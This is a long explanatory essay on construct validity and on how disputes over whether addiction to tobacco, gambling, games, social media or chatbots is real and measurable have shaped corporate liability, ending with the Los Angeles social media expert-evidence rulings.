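# How disputes over whether a harm is real and measurable shape accountability for AI products

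## What construct validity means and where accountability depends on it

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the claim that a test measures what it is named for, such as the claim that a high score on an "addiction" questionnaire indicates addiction. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability. It now matters to makers of AI products because people who say a chatbot harmed them often describe the harm as addiction, emotional dependence or "AI psychosis" (an informal label for delusions and other psychotic symptoms associated with chatbot use), none of which can be observed directly.

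If a plaintiff says, "The chatbot made me addicted," a court has to ask whether chatbot addiction is a real condition, whether it can be measured, and whether this product caused it. The company benefits if the answer to any of these questions is no. Each question needs its own evidence, and much of the confusion in these disputes comes from answering one with evidence about another. A questionnaire can give consistent results even if the condition it is meant to measure isn't real, and a survey can find many heavy users even if the product caused none of their problems. Someone who can't stop using a chatbot may also be unwell even though the condition has no entry in the DSM-5 or the ICD-11, the diagnostic manuals of the American Psychiatric Association and the World Health Organization.

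### Constructs, and the numbers that stand for them

Addiction is a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe and have to infer from signs. Intelligence and anxiety are constructs too. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that even hunger can be one. An experimenter can record the hours since an animal last ate, but if the experimenter uses "hunger" to mean a need in the animal's tissues, the hours are only a stand-in, because they leave out how much energy the animal has spent.

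An operationalisation is the procedure that turns a construct into a number. For chatbot addiction, it might be a count of hours per day, a set of agree-or-disagree statements about craving and failed attempts to quit, or a program that sorts conversations into categories. These procedures will pick out somewhat different people. Someone who uses a chatbot nine hours a day for work would score high on hours but might score zero on the statements about craving and quitting.

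Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One form is stability over time, and unstable scores can do real damage. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A person's teaching is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the model was probably picking up something else. But scores should change when the thing being measured changes. If people recover from compulsive chatbot use within weeks, a good questionnaire should give them different scores in March and in May.

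Researchers who publish a new questionnaire more often report another form of reliability, internal consistency: how far people's answers to its different questions go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised version, with *k* questions and a mean correlation of *r* between pairs of them, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k \cdot r}{1 + (k-1) \cdot r}$$

Ten questions with a mean correlation of 0.5 give a Cronbach's alpha of 5 / 5.5, or 0.91. A University of Michigan teaching page, SOCR's *SMHS Cronbachs*, rates 0.9 or higher as excellent and suitable for high-stakes testing. But the formula uses only the number of questions and the mean correlation between answers, not what the questions are about. Ten statements about loneliness and ten about liking the product would both give 0.91 if their answers had a mean correlation of 0.5, whatever the researcher titled the form.

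Adding questions also raises alpha, even if the mean correlation between them doesn't change. At the same correlation of 0.5, five questions give an alpha of 0.83 and twenty give 0.95. Cortina (1993) pointed out in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?* that a three-question scale needs a mean correlation of 0.57 to reach an alpha of 0.80, while a ten-question scale needs only 0.28.

Cortina calculated alpha for a scale that mixes two unrelated subjects. The scale has twelve questions, six on each subject, and answers correlate at 0.70 within each six and at zero between them. Of the 66 pairs of questions, 30 fall within a set, so the mean correlation over the whole scale is 30 × 0.70 / 66, about 0.32, and alpha comes to 0.85. Most journals would accept that without comment, but as Cortina put it, such a test measures something consistently, and what it measures remains unknown. If six of the questions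 concerned distress when the chatbot is unavailable and the other six concerned how much fun it is, the total score would look dependable but would not show whether a high scorer was suffering or merely keen.

A very high alpha can be a bad sign. A researcher can get one by asking the same question ten times in slightly different words, but the resulting scale covers very little of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may lower validity, and that researchers should count it in a test's favour only when their theory of the trait predicts it.

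### What counts as evidence of validity

Consistency is not enough to make a test valid, but some tests can also be checked against an outcome. An employer who wants to know whether a test with wooden blocks picks out good machinists can wait and see who turns out to be a good machinist. This is predictive validity, the power of a score to forecast something outside the test, and the employer doesn't need to know what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with the harder case, in which no outside criterion settles the matter. For example, researchers can't check a questionnaire on chatbot addiction against a blood test, because none exists. They have to build a case from several kinds of evidence, none of them decisive.

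Content validity is how fully a measure covers the construct. A scale that asks only about time spent leaves out loss of control and disruption to a person's life, which most people would consider central to addiction. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, such as a clinician's interview. This evidence is only as good as the other measure, and two questionnaires adapted from the same earlier one will tend to agree whether or not either is sound. Discriminant validity means that the measure does not merely track something else, such as enthusiasm, heavy use or depression. It is probably the hardest kind to establish for the harms in this field, because people who score high on a chatbot scale may well have already been lonely or depressed.

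Cronbach and Meehl illustrated construct validation with an invented example. A test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test could measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further research finds that scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with a diagnosed anxiety state score highest, followed by patients with reactive depression and then people without a diagnosis. The scores show almost no correlation with social class or career aims, though they should correlate with both if the test measured ambition. Anxiety now looks like the better interpretation. The near-zero correlations are as important to that conclusion as the high ones, but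 a researcher promoting a new scale has the least incentive to look for them.

Correlations can also put rough bounds on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the construct. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at an inventive laboratory task, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 36 per cent. That share is then somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range but more informative than simply calling the test "validated".

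Suppose a chatbot addiction scale correlates at 0.60 with a depression scale. A company's expert might argue that over a third of the addiction score is just depression. That follows only if addiction and depression should be unrelated, and there is little reason to expect that, since each could plausibly lead to the other. Scales for two related constructs should correlate about as strongly as the constructs themselves do. Judging how strong that relationship should be here requires a theory of chatbot addiction.

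Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from such a theory, a set of claimed connections to other constructs and to observable behaviour that they called a nomological network. People who do not share the theory cannot agree on the validation. One psychologist may use "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Similarly, when one expert takes "addiction" to require tolerance and withdrawal and another takes it to mean use that a person cannot control despite harm, more data will not settle their disagreement.

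A young or vague construct can still have value. Temperature began as the observation that some things feel hotter than others. Mercury columns agreed only roughly with touch, but they gave more regular results. A physical theory eventually explained why, and the thermometer replaced touch as the standard. Nearly every measurement in science could be said to have begun with a hunch, so a company has a weak objection to "chatbot addiction" if it objects only that clinicians began with one. A better objection would be that measurement of chatbot addiction has not yet improved on that hunch.

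### Whether the attribute has to exist

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick combined the separate types of validity into a single concept. He treated validity as a judgement about what scores mean and whether they justify a proposed use, rather than as a property of the test itself. Calling a scale "validated" is therefore incomplete without saying what for, because the scale may be good enough to compare two large groups of users but too crude to show that one particular person is ill. Messick also named the two main ways an assessment goes wrong. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow to cover what it should, and construct-irrelevant variance occurs when a test is so broad that other things affect the score. An addiction scale that asked only about hours online and love of the product would have both faults, because it would miss loss of control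 and count enthusiasm towards the score.

More controversially, he counted the social consequences of using a test as part of the evidence about its validity. In his view, harm counts against a test's validity only if it happens because the test misses part of what it should measure or picks up something else. Harm from an accurate score is a policy problem. A company worried that an addiction label will stigmatise ordinary users would have to say whether it thinks the measure is flawed or the label is accurate but harmful.

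Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that this whole tradition had drifted from the point. They proposed two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists, and if differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other measures are, on this view, the wrong place to look; researchers should study the process by which the attribute produces the answers. (The causation here runs from the condition to the score. Whether the chatbot caused the condition is a further matter.)

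The disagreement bears directly on the plaintiff's sentence. Under the older view, a researcher can begin measuring chatbot addiction with a provisional theory and accumulate evidence over time. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a construct is "at best adopted", never shown to be correct. Borsboom and colleagues argued instead that if the condition does not exist, no pattern of correlations can make a questionnaire a valid measure of it.

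The stricter standard of validity, which requires that the condition itself produce the test scores, has some merit in a courtroom, because a plaintiff claims that something happened to her, not that two sets of scores correlate. But it is very demanding. Clinicians use depression scales every day, yet researchers don't understand well how the illness leads a patient to tick a particular box. A defendant who holds chatbot addiction to this standard should be ready to explain why depression meets it. The looser standard, which accepts correlations between scores as evidence, is too easy to meet, since with enough questionnaires and respondents almost any plausible-sounding trait will show some supporting correlations.

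### The framework in AI evaluation

Computer scientists took up these ideas late, while studying unfairness in automated systems. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many unfair outcomes arise from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. COMPAS, which American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because police arrest some innocent people and miss many guilty ones, and where policing is racially skewed, the scores will be too. Hospitals that wanted to find the patients most in need of extra care used software that predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and only 18 per cent of the patients whom one such model selected were Black.

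Jacobs and Wallach also discussed "essentially contested" constructs, meaning that people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Their example was fairness. Journalists showed that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Mathematicians then proved that no such system can satisfy both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates. People were disagreeing about what fairness is, which is a dispute about values. Jacobs and Wallach did not rule out measuring contested constructs, but they asked anyone who measures one to say which understanding they have chosen.

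*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to generative AI, which produces text or images. It separates four levels: the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term; the systematised concept, which is an explicit definition that states which observable signs count; the instruments, such as classifiers and instructions to human raters; and the measurements themselves. Its running example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator must first choose the groups and the linguistic patterns that count, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease, and only then decide who will do the counting and how. Disabled people might object that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". Better counting would not resolve that objection, because it concerns the definition.

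Wallach and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a tool for measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. In two widely used tests for stereotyping, paid raters were given a loose definition and left to apply their own ideas of what a stereotype is. Developers could easily make the same mistake with emotional dependence. If one counts users who say they prefer the chatbot to their friends, and another counts users who become distressed when it is unavailable, they will publish different percentages under the same heading, and a reader could mistake a difference in definition for a difference in safety. Wallach and colleagues add that evidence of a measure's validity in one setting does not automatically apply in another, and that higher stakes should require stronger evidence.

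The instrument is now often a language model that scores the output of another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's types of validity to these automated judges. The problem with alpha applies here too, because a language model may label ten thousand conversations very consistently and still be labeling the wrong thing.

### Where a company's liability or duties can turn on it

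Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a type of harm at all, from specific causation, whether it caused this person's harm. With cigarettes, general causation is whether smoking can cause lung cancer, and specific causation is whether it caused this smoker's tumour. Both are harder to prove when the construct is contested. If one study offered to prove general causation counted hours of use and another counted failed attempts to quit, they may not have measured the same harm. Specific causation raises a problem of discriminant validity, because a plaintiff who was already depressed has to show which of her difficulties came from the product, with a measure that may not separate them from her depression.

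American judges may have to address the dispute before any jury hears it, because they screen expert witnesses and can exclude one whose methods are unsound. Lawyers call sound testimony "reliable", which is closer to what psychologists mean by "valid". A high alpha therefore does not by itself make an expert's questionnaire reliable in the legal sense.

The construct also matters outside personal-injury claims. If a company tells the public that its product is not addictive, a regulator can call the statement false only if "addictive" has a definite enough meaning. Legislators can write their own definition into a statute without waiting for researchers, but someone then has to apply it to actual users. A developer that tests its models for emotional dependence before release must choose a definition and a passing score. If the definition is narrow, a model can pass even though its users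 suffer harm that a broader definition would have counted.

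## How nicotine, gambling and gaming came to be called addictions

Cigarette makers argued for decades that smoking was a habit, not an addiction. They relied on a distinction that a World Health Organization (WHO) committee drew in 1957 with alcohol and opiates in mind. The committee defined "drug addiction" as a state of periodic or chronic intoxication. The addict had an overpowering need for the drug, would get it by any means, tended to raise the dose, depended on it psychologically and usually physically, and harmed society as well as himself. The committee defined "drug habituation" as a desire without a compulsion, with little or no increase in dose and harm mainly to the user.

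### Nicotine

Science only partly explains where the WHO drew the line between addictive and habit-forming drugs. Mars and Ling (2008), in a history of expert testimony about tobacco, found that the organisation also had drug control in mind. Addictive drugs came under international controls, while habit-forming ones needed only national controls and warnings. Yet alcohol met the definition of an addictive drug, and the United Nations had no intention of controlling it.

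In 1964 a committee of ten scientists reported to the US Surgeon General that heavy smokers had at least twenty times the non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* describes the committee as hedging on addiction. The committee copied the WHO's definitions word for word and classed smoking as a habituation, but added that this did not mean the habit was easy to break.

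The pharmacologist Maurice Seevers led the committee's work on this question. He resigned as a consultant to the American Tobacco Company for the duration, but an internal company memorandum recorded that he wanted the position back afterwards. Another member, Charles LeMaistre, told Mars and Ling that the rest of the committee thought smoking was addictive, but that Seevers convinced them they could not depart from the WHO. Yet Seevers himself had written in 1962 that neither term was worth keeping. The American Cancer Society had nominated him, and Mars and Ling consider the evidence of industry influence suggestive but not conclusive. Stigma probably mattered too, because psychiatrists then thought addicts had serious personality defects and several committee members smoked. That same year, the WHO replaced both terms with a single one, "dependence".

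The official American position changed 24 years later, when Surgeon General C. Everett Koop concluded in *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (1988) that cigarettes are addicting, that nicotine is the drug responsible, and that the processes involved resemble those in heroin and cocaine addiction. Koop's main criterion for addiction was that a drug acting on the brain largely controls what the user does. Tolerance, withdrawal, relapse and use despite harm also counted, but intoxication no longer did. In response to the objection that many smokers quit without help, he argued that most users of narcotics never get beyond occasional use and that, of those who do, about 30 per cent recover on their own.

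The decision to call nicotine addictive rested partly on new evidence. Researchers first showed in 1980 that nicotine binds to specific sites in the brain, and later described its effects on the brain's chemical signalling. But the American Psychiatric Association added "tobacco dependence" to its manual that same year, before most of this work was done, on the basis of smokers' behaviour. Someone could also accept all the new findings and still deny that nicotine met the 1957 definition, because smokers are not intoxicated. When a questioner raised this with Jack Henningfield, a scientific editor of the 1988 report, he replied, "It depends how heavily they weighted that factor."

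The word "addiction" mattered to tobacco companies because they argued that smokers chose to smoke when smokers with lung cancer sued them. In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, passed on a warning from Philip Morris's lawyers that they could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. In April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress that nicotine was not addictive. One of them, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, said cigarettes did not meet the "classic definition" of addiction because "There is no intoxication." His reasoning fit the definition that the WHO had dropped thirty years earlier.

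Mars and Ling compared the testimony of eight expert witnesses in tobacco lawsuits, four for each side. The industry's four, all company scientists, had disputed that smoking was an addiction, and one compared the difficulty of quitting to that of giving up cakes and chocolate on a diet. In October 1999 Philip Morris publicly accepted that smoking was addictive, and industry witnesses who testified after that date softened their views. When a lawyer asked Richard Carchman, the company's former vice president of research, what had changed scientifically between 1994 and 2000, he answered, "Nothing." The smokers' experts did not change their position, though two of them were defending a definition they had helped to write. Eight witnesses is a small sample, and Mars and Ling deliberately chose defence experts on the industry's payroll, but Carchman's answer suggests that science did not determine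 the definition.

The US government sued the major tobacco companies under racketeering law, accusing them of decades of fraud. Their lawyers argued at trial that the word "addiction" was vague and politically motivated, according to Convenience Store News' *Addiction to Tobacco Disputed in Racketeering Suit*. After nine months of hearings, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in 2006. They argued on appeal that they had only kept to an older, narrower definition of addiction, and that she had turned a semantic dispute into a fraud case.

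The D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument without ruling on which definition was correct. It held that even a partly true statement could be fraud if the speaker intended it to mislead. Kessler had found that the companies used the narrow definition to mislead people about how hard it is to quit, and their own documents showed that they knew better. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A Philip Morris scientist told the company's president in 1974 that calling smoking a habit did not adequately explain it. In public, the Tobacco Institute compared smokers' attachment to cigarettes with a liking for tennis, candy and hamburgers. Industry representatives had also testified that nicotine caused neither addiction nor dependence, and the precise meaning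 of "addiction" did not matter for that statement.

This precedent is narrow because the government won by showing that the companies told customers one thing and believed another. It did not have to prove that any particular smoker was addicted, or that anyone bought cigarettes because of a false statement. The court accepted reckless disregard for the truth as enough, but a company whose researchers honestly disagreed would still be much harder to hold liable on this reasoning. Kessler based liability on what the companies had told consumers, and left six instances of testimony to Congress out of her findings because the law protects attempts to persuade legislators.

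Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, but she refused the government's request for a national programme to help smokers quit. Public Citizen's *Major Ruling in Federal Tobacco Litigation* reproduces one correction, saying that smoking is highly addictive and that companies designed cigarettes with enough nicotine "to create and sustain addiction". Medical Xpress (2015) reported that an appeals panel removed a preamble about past deception but kept the wording on addiction. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the notices ran in 2017 and 2018, more than a decade after the judgment.

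Individual smokers who sue have had more to prove. In 2006 Florida's Supreme Court broke up a large class action, *Engle v. Liggett*, but let its former members rely on the jury's finding that nicotine is addictive. That settled general causation for all of them, but each still has to prove specific causation at trial by showing that he or she was addicted and that the addiction led to the disease.

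### Gambling

Pathological gambling was a diagnosis for 33 years before the American Psychiatric Association classed it as an addiction. The association added it to the third edition of its manual, DSM-III, in 1980 as an impulse-control disorder, alongside kleptomania and fire-setting. In DSM-5, in 2013, it renamed the condition "gambling disorder" and moved it to the chapter on drugs and alcohol, which it retitled "Substance-Related and Addictive Disorders". This was the first time the manual had classed a behaviour as an addiction, as *Component Model of Addiction Treatment* points out.

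The manual's reviewers also considered internet gaming, general internet use, shopping, exercise and work, according to *Video Game Addiction in Gambling Disorder*, but accepted none of them. The case for including gambling was that it resembled drug and alcohol addiction. The symptoms were similar, the same people often had both conditions, and researchers had found shared genetic vulnerabilities, similar deficits in thinking and decision-making, and similar responses to treatment.

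*Illicit Drug Use and Problem Gambling* summarises arguments that the psychologist Nancy Petry set out on both sides. Gamblers take no substance. People who stop using drugs often feel better once withdrawal has passed, but a gambler who stops still has the debts. Drug use also has no real equivalent to chasing losses, which means betting more to win back what one has lost.

As in Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety example, the case for the move rests on a pattern of findings, some weaker than others. The two conditions often occur together, but this is weak evidence because depression is also common among problem gamblers, and nobody proposed moving gambling to the chapter on mood disorders. Treatment response is also weak evidence, because cognitive behavioural therapy, the most common psychological treatment for gambling disorder, helps people with anxiety too. The shared deficits and genetic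 vulnerabilities seem to be stronger evidence, though they would also fit a general problem with impulse control, which is how the manual originally classified gambling.

The association also changed who qualified. The previous edition required five of ten criteria, and DSM-5 requires four of nine. It dropped the criterion of committing illegal acts to pay for gambling. *Psychiatric morbidity and gambling disorder* explains that illegal acts also count towards a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder, so dropping the criterion was a sensible way to help distinguish the two diagnoses. But anyone who met five of the old ten criteria still meets at least four of the remaining nine, and people who meet exactly four of the nine now qualify as well. The group with the disorder could therefore grow but not shrink, even if nobody's gambling changed.

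A diagnosis's place in the manual affects whether insurers pay for treatment and what researchers study, as *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* notes. It has done much less to make casinos liable. In *Caesars Riverboat Casino v. Kephart* (2010), a woman who had lost $125,000 in one night argued that the casino had enticed her although it knew she was a compulsive gambler. Indiana's Supreme Court held that the state's gambling laws, which let people bar themselves from casinos, ruled out her claim. In 2013, Australia's High Court ruled against Harry Kakavas, who had lost 20.5 million Australian dollars at a Melbourne casino.

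Both gamblers lost their cases, but not because they lacked a recognised disorder. Tobacco companies lost in court after their experts had spent years disputing the definition of addiction. An entry in the diagnostic manual can help a plaintiff, but these cases depended more on what the company knew, what it told customers, and whether the court thought the company owed them any protection from their own choices.

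### From internet addiction to gaming disorder

Internet addiction began as a joke in 1995, when the New York psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg posted a mock diagnosis of "internet addiction disorder" online, written in the style of the DSM. The symptoms included dreams about the internet and typing movements of the fingers. He meant to make fun of the DSM, but people wrote to tell him that they had the condition. Goldberg did not believe that it existed, and he objected that if addiction covered everything people overdo, they could be addicted to books or jogging. The letters are weak evidence against him, because a list of common experiences will sound familiar to many people whether or not it describes an illness.

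The American psychologist Kimberly Young took the idea of internet addiction seriously and adapted the DSM's gambling criteria into eight yes-or-no questions about internet use. They covered preoccupation, a need for more and more time online, failed attempts to cut down, restlessness when cutting down, staying on longer than intended, risking a job or relationship, lying about use, and going online to escape problems. Five yes answers made a person "dependent". In her 1998 study, 396 of 496 respondents qualified, and they spent about 38 hours a week online for purposes other than work or study, compared with about five for the rest. But Young had recruited partly through online support groups for internet addiction, so the proportion who qualified mostly reflects who answered her notices.

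Young had simply borrowed criteria from one disorder. The British psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed a general test for any activity. In *A "Components" Model of Addiction within a Biopsychosocial Framework* (2005) he listed six components:

- **Salience**: the activity dominates the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour.
- **Mood modification**: the person uses it for a buzz or to escape.
- **Tolerance**: the person needs more of it to get the same effect.
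- **Withdrawal**: the person feels irritable or low when unable to do it.
- **Conflict**: it causes trouble with other people, with work or other interests, or within the person.
- **Relapse**: the person returns to the old pattern after a period of control.

Griffiths required all six. He later illustrated the point with two men who each played online games for up to 14 hours a day. Despite their similar hours, he considered only one of them addicted, because playing was damaging that man's marriage and work. The other man was single and unemployed, and the game displaced nothing he minded losing.

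Many questionnaires on gaming, and now some on chatbots, draw on these components, but their designers often don't require a person to meet all six. In a survey of people who played the online game *Asheron's Call*, published in 2007, John Charlton and Ian Danforth found that tolerance, euphoria and frequent thoughts about the game went with high engagement, which need not be harmful. Conflict, withdrawal, relapse and letting the game crowd out other activities were better signs of addiction. A questionnaire that counts every component equally and requires only half of them can therefore classify an enthusiastic player as addicted even when the game does them no harm.

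The American Psychiatric Association put "internet gaming disorder" in a section of DSM-5 for conditions that need more research, so it is not an official diagnosis. The entry has nine criteria: preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, failure to control play, loss of other interests, continued play despite problems, lying about it, playing to escape low moods, and risking or losing a relationship, job or education. A person must meet at least five within a year. There are 256 combinations that qualify, and two people with the condition might have only one criterion in common. A teenager could meet five without losing control of his playing or doing badly at school, if he thought about games constantly, wanted more time on them, sulked without them, used them to forget a bad day and lied to his parents about playing.

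The WHO chose a narrower definition for "gaming disorder" in ICD-11, which its member states adopted in 2019. A person must have lost control over gaming, given it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continued despite negative consequences. This pattern must seriously impair the person's life and should normally have lasted at least 12 months. Tolerance and withdrawal are not required. The teenager in the example would probably not qualify. Gambling and gaming are the only behaviours that ICD-11 names as addictive disorders, and neither manual lists social media addiction.

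### The objections and the replies

As researchers applied the word "addiction" to more activities, others in the field began to object to their method. Joël Billieux and colleagues described it as a recipe in *Are We Overpathologizing Everyday Life?* (2015). A researcher notices people doing something a great deal and assumes it is an addiction, adapts a questionnaire from the criteria for drug addiction, and then looks for risk factors already known from drug addiction. This procedure is unlikely to show that the assumption was wrong. It also does not examine why a particular person overdoes a particular activity, which someone treating that person would need to know.

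Researchers have even applied criteria for drug dependence to Argentine tango. In 2013 Rémi Targhetta and colleagues published a French survey of 1,129 dancers. About 45 per cent were dependent on tango by the DSM's criteria for drug dependence, but about 7 per cent were by another set of criteria. Because nearly half the dancers met the DSM criteria, and those classed as dependent reported far more good effects than bad ones, the criteria were probably measuring enthusiasm.

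In a 2017 open debate paper, Espen Aarseth and 25 other scholars made similar arguments against the WHO's proposal. They accepted that some people have serious problems with gaming but doubted that a new disorder was the explanation. They argued that the research was poor, that its measures relied too heavily on criteria for gambling and drug use, and that experts did not agree on the symptoms. They expected a formal diagnosis to feed moral panic, lead doctors to treat many healthy children, and stigmatise millions of ordinary players. They also thought it would hold research back, because scientists would try to confirm the disorder instead of asking where normal play ends.

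The WHO's supporters replied that patients were already seeking help. A four-year consultation preceded the entry for gaming disorder, according to *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, an article in the WHO's own *Bulletin*, and members of Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists and the addiction division of the American Psychological Association welcomed the result. Vladimir Poznyak of the WHO said the entry would help clinicians diagnose and treat people. Griffiths and several colleagues thought Aarseth's group had undermined its own case by conceding that problematic gaming exists. Supporters answered the worry about healthy children by saying that the definition requires serious impairment, which most keen players do not have.

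Billieux was one of those supporters. In *Functional Impairment Matters in the Screening and Diagnosis of Gaming Disorder* (2017), he and his co-authors, including Poznyak, argued that requiring impairment would protect enthusiasts from a false diagnosis. His support was consistent with his earlier objection to labelling people as addicts because their habits resembled a drug user's, since the WHO's definition depends much less on that resemblance than the DSM's does.

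Requiring impairment answers much of the complaint about false positives, at least when clinicians apply the definition carefully, but it doesn't establish what caused the impairment. A depressed student who stops going to lectures and plays games all day meets the description, but depression might have caused both the absences and the gaming. Aarseth's group had a good argument here, though supporters could fairly reply that depression often accompanies drinking too, and doctors still diagnose alcohol dependence. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, found continuing debate over whether the diagnoses are valid and whether they apply equally well across cultures.

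### How many people qualify, and what the industry says

Estimates of how common gaming addiction is have changed with the definition. Jeroen Lemmens, Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter published a seven-question scale for Dutch teenagers in 2009, with one question for each of Griffiths's components and one about problems caused by gaming. From the same answers, about 2 per cent of the teenagers counted as addicted if they had to meet all seven criteria, and about 9 per cent if four were enough.

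Estimates of how common problem gaming is also vary between studies, partly because the studies define it differently. Christopher Ferguson, Mark Coulson and Jane Barnett pooled earlier research in 2011 and found a rate of about 6 per cent overall, but only about 3 per cent in studies that measured whether gaming interfered with a person's life. Using the DSM-5 criteria, Andrew Przybylski, Netta Weinstein and Kou Murayama reported in 2017 that between 0.3 and 1 per cent of the general population in four Western countries might qualify. Matthew Stevens and colleagues put the worldwide figure at about 3 per cent in 2021, or about 2 per cent when they included only studies with better sampling. The studies also surveyed different people, so the definition does not explain every gap. Someone who wants a high or low figure can find one in the published research and cite it accurately.

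A low rate of gaming disorder can still mean many people have it. If a game has 100 million players, a rate of 0.5 per cent is half a million people. A company that cites a low rate in its defence has also accepted that the disorder can be counted.

The games industry went further than its academic allies. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents American games companies, responded to the WHO's draft in January 2018 by declaring that common sense and objective research proved that "video games are not addictive". It compared gamers to avid sports fans and argued that the label trivialised real conditions such as depression. Aarseth's group had argued that the evidence was too weak to establish a disorder, which is a reason for doubt but not proof that games are harmless. Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and other supporters of the WHO entry warned in 2018 that the industry had an interest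 in denying the problem to avoid responsibility. They were right to point this out, but the industry's interest does not affect whether the critics' arguments are sound.

Parents in Quebec cited the WHO's recognition of gaming disorder when they sued Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, alleging that the game had addicted their children. Epic pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association still wanted more research. In December 2022 Judge Sylvain Lussier allowed the case to go ahead as a class action. The parents needed only an arguable case at that stage, and he did not decide whether *Fortnite* is addictive. But he did not think that disagreement among experts made the claim frivolous, and he observed that the harmful effects of tobacco had not been recognised overnight either.

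## The Los Angeles trials: may a jury hear about an addiction no manual lists?

Neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5 lists an addiction to social media, so young people who sue social media companies cannot cite an ICD-11 diagnosis as the parents who sued over *Fortnite* could. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Superior Court had to decide whether the lack of a listed diagnosis should keep their experts from testifying before a jury. She oversees coordinated lawsuits in which minors or their parents allege that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube damaged the minors' mental health. The court tries a few "bellwether" cases first, so that both sides can see how juries respond to the evidence before they settle or fight the rest. Claims Journal reported in *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026) that the four companies behind these platforms faced more than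 3,000 individual complaints.

### The test for expert evidence

California judges screen experts under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 state Supreme Court decision about a dental implant company's lost profits. A judge must exclude an opinion if it is speculative, if it rests on material an expert could not reasonably use, or if that material does not support the expert's reasons. The judge examines the method and the logic but may not choose between competing experts or settle a scientific controversy. Experts must also be as rigorous in court as specialists in their field are in their professional work.

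*Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024) shows how much room this leaves when there is little research. A railway worker who had breathed diesel exhaust on the job died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and his son sued. One of the son's experts, Dr Salmon, estimated that such exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that the exposure was more likely than not a cause of the lymphoma. The trial judge excluded his testimony because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer.

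The Court of Appeal reversed the decision and held that experts do not need a published study that states their conclusion. Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, finds only associations, and someone has to judge whether together they point to a cause. The court added that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose the chance to have their case heard because the medical literature is incomplete. It also held that Salmon could reach a conclusion that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had not.

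The social media companies relied instead on *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which another panel applied the same principles and upheld the exclusion of an expert. He had blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure based on a single trial. He admitted that its result could have been chance, and he disregarded other human studies that had found no link. His reasoning was poor, whereas Salmon's problem was a shortage of research, which California courts excuse much more readily.

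*Garner* is an imperfect fit for the social media cases, though. The dispute in *Garner* was about what had caused the man's lymphoma, and nobody seems to have doubted that he had it. The social media companies disputed both the illness and its cause. Inferring that a disease exists is a bigger step than inferring a new cause for a known disease, and the Court of Appeal had considered only the inference about cause.

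### The objections to "social media addiction"

The plaintiffs offered eleven experts on general causation, and the companies asked Kuhl to exclude them all. Defence lawyers indicated at the hearing that excluding the experts could end hundreds of claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress*. On 22 September 2025, in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Kuhl ruled that ten of the eleven could testify, as Bronstad (2025) reported in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*. But she barred them from discussing what the companies intended, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*.

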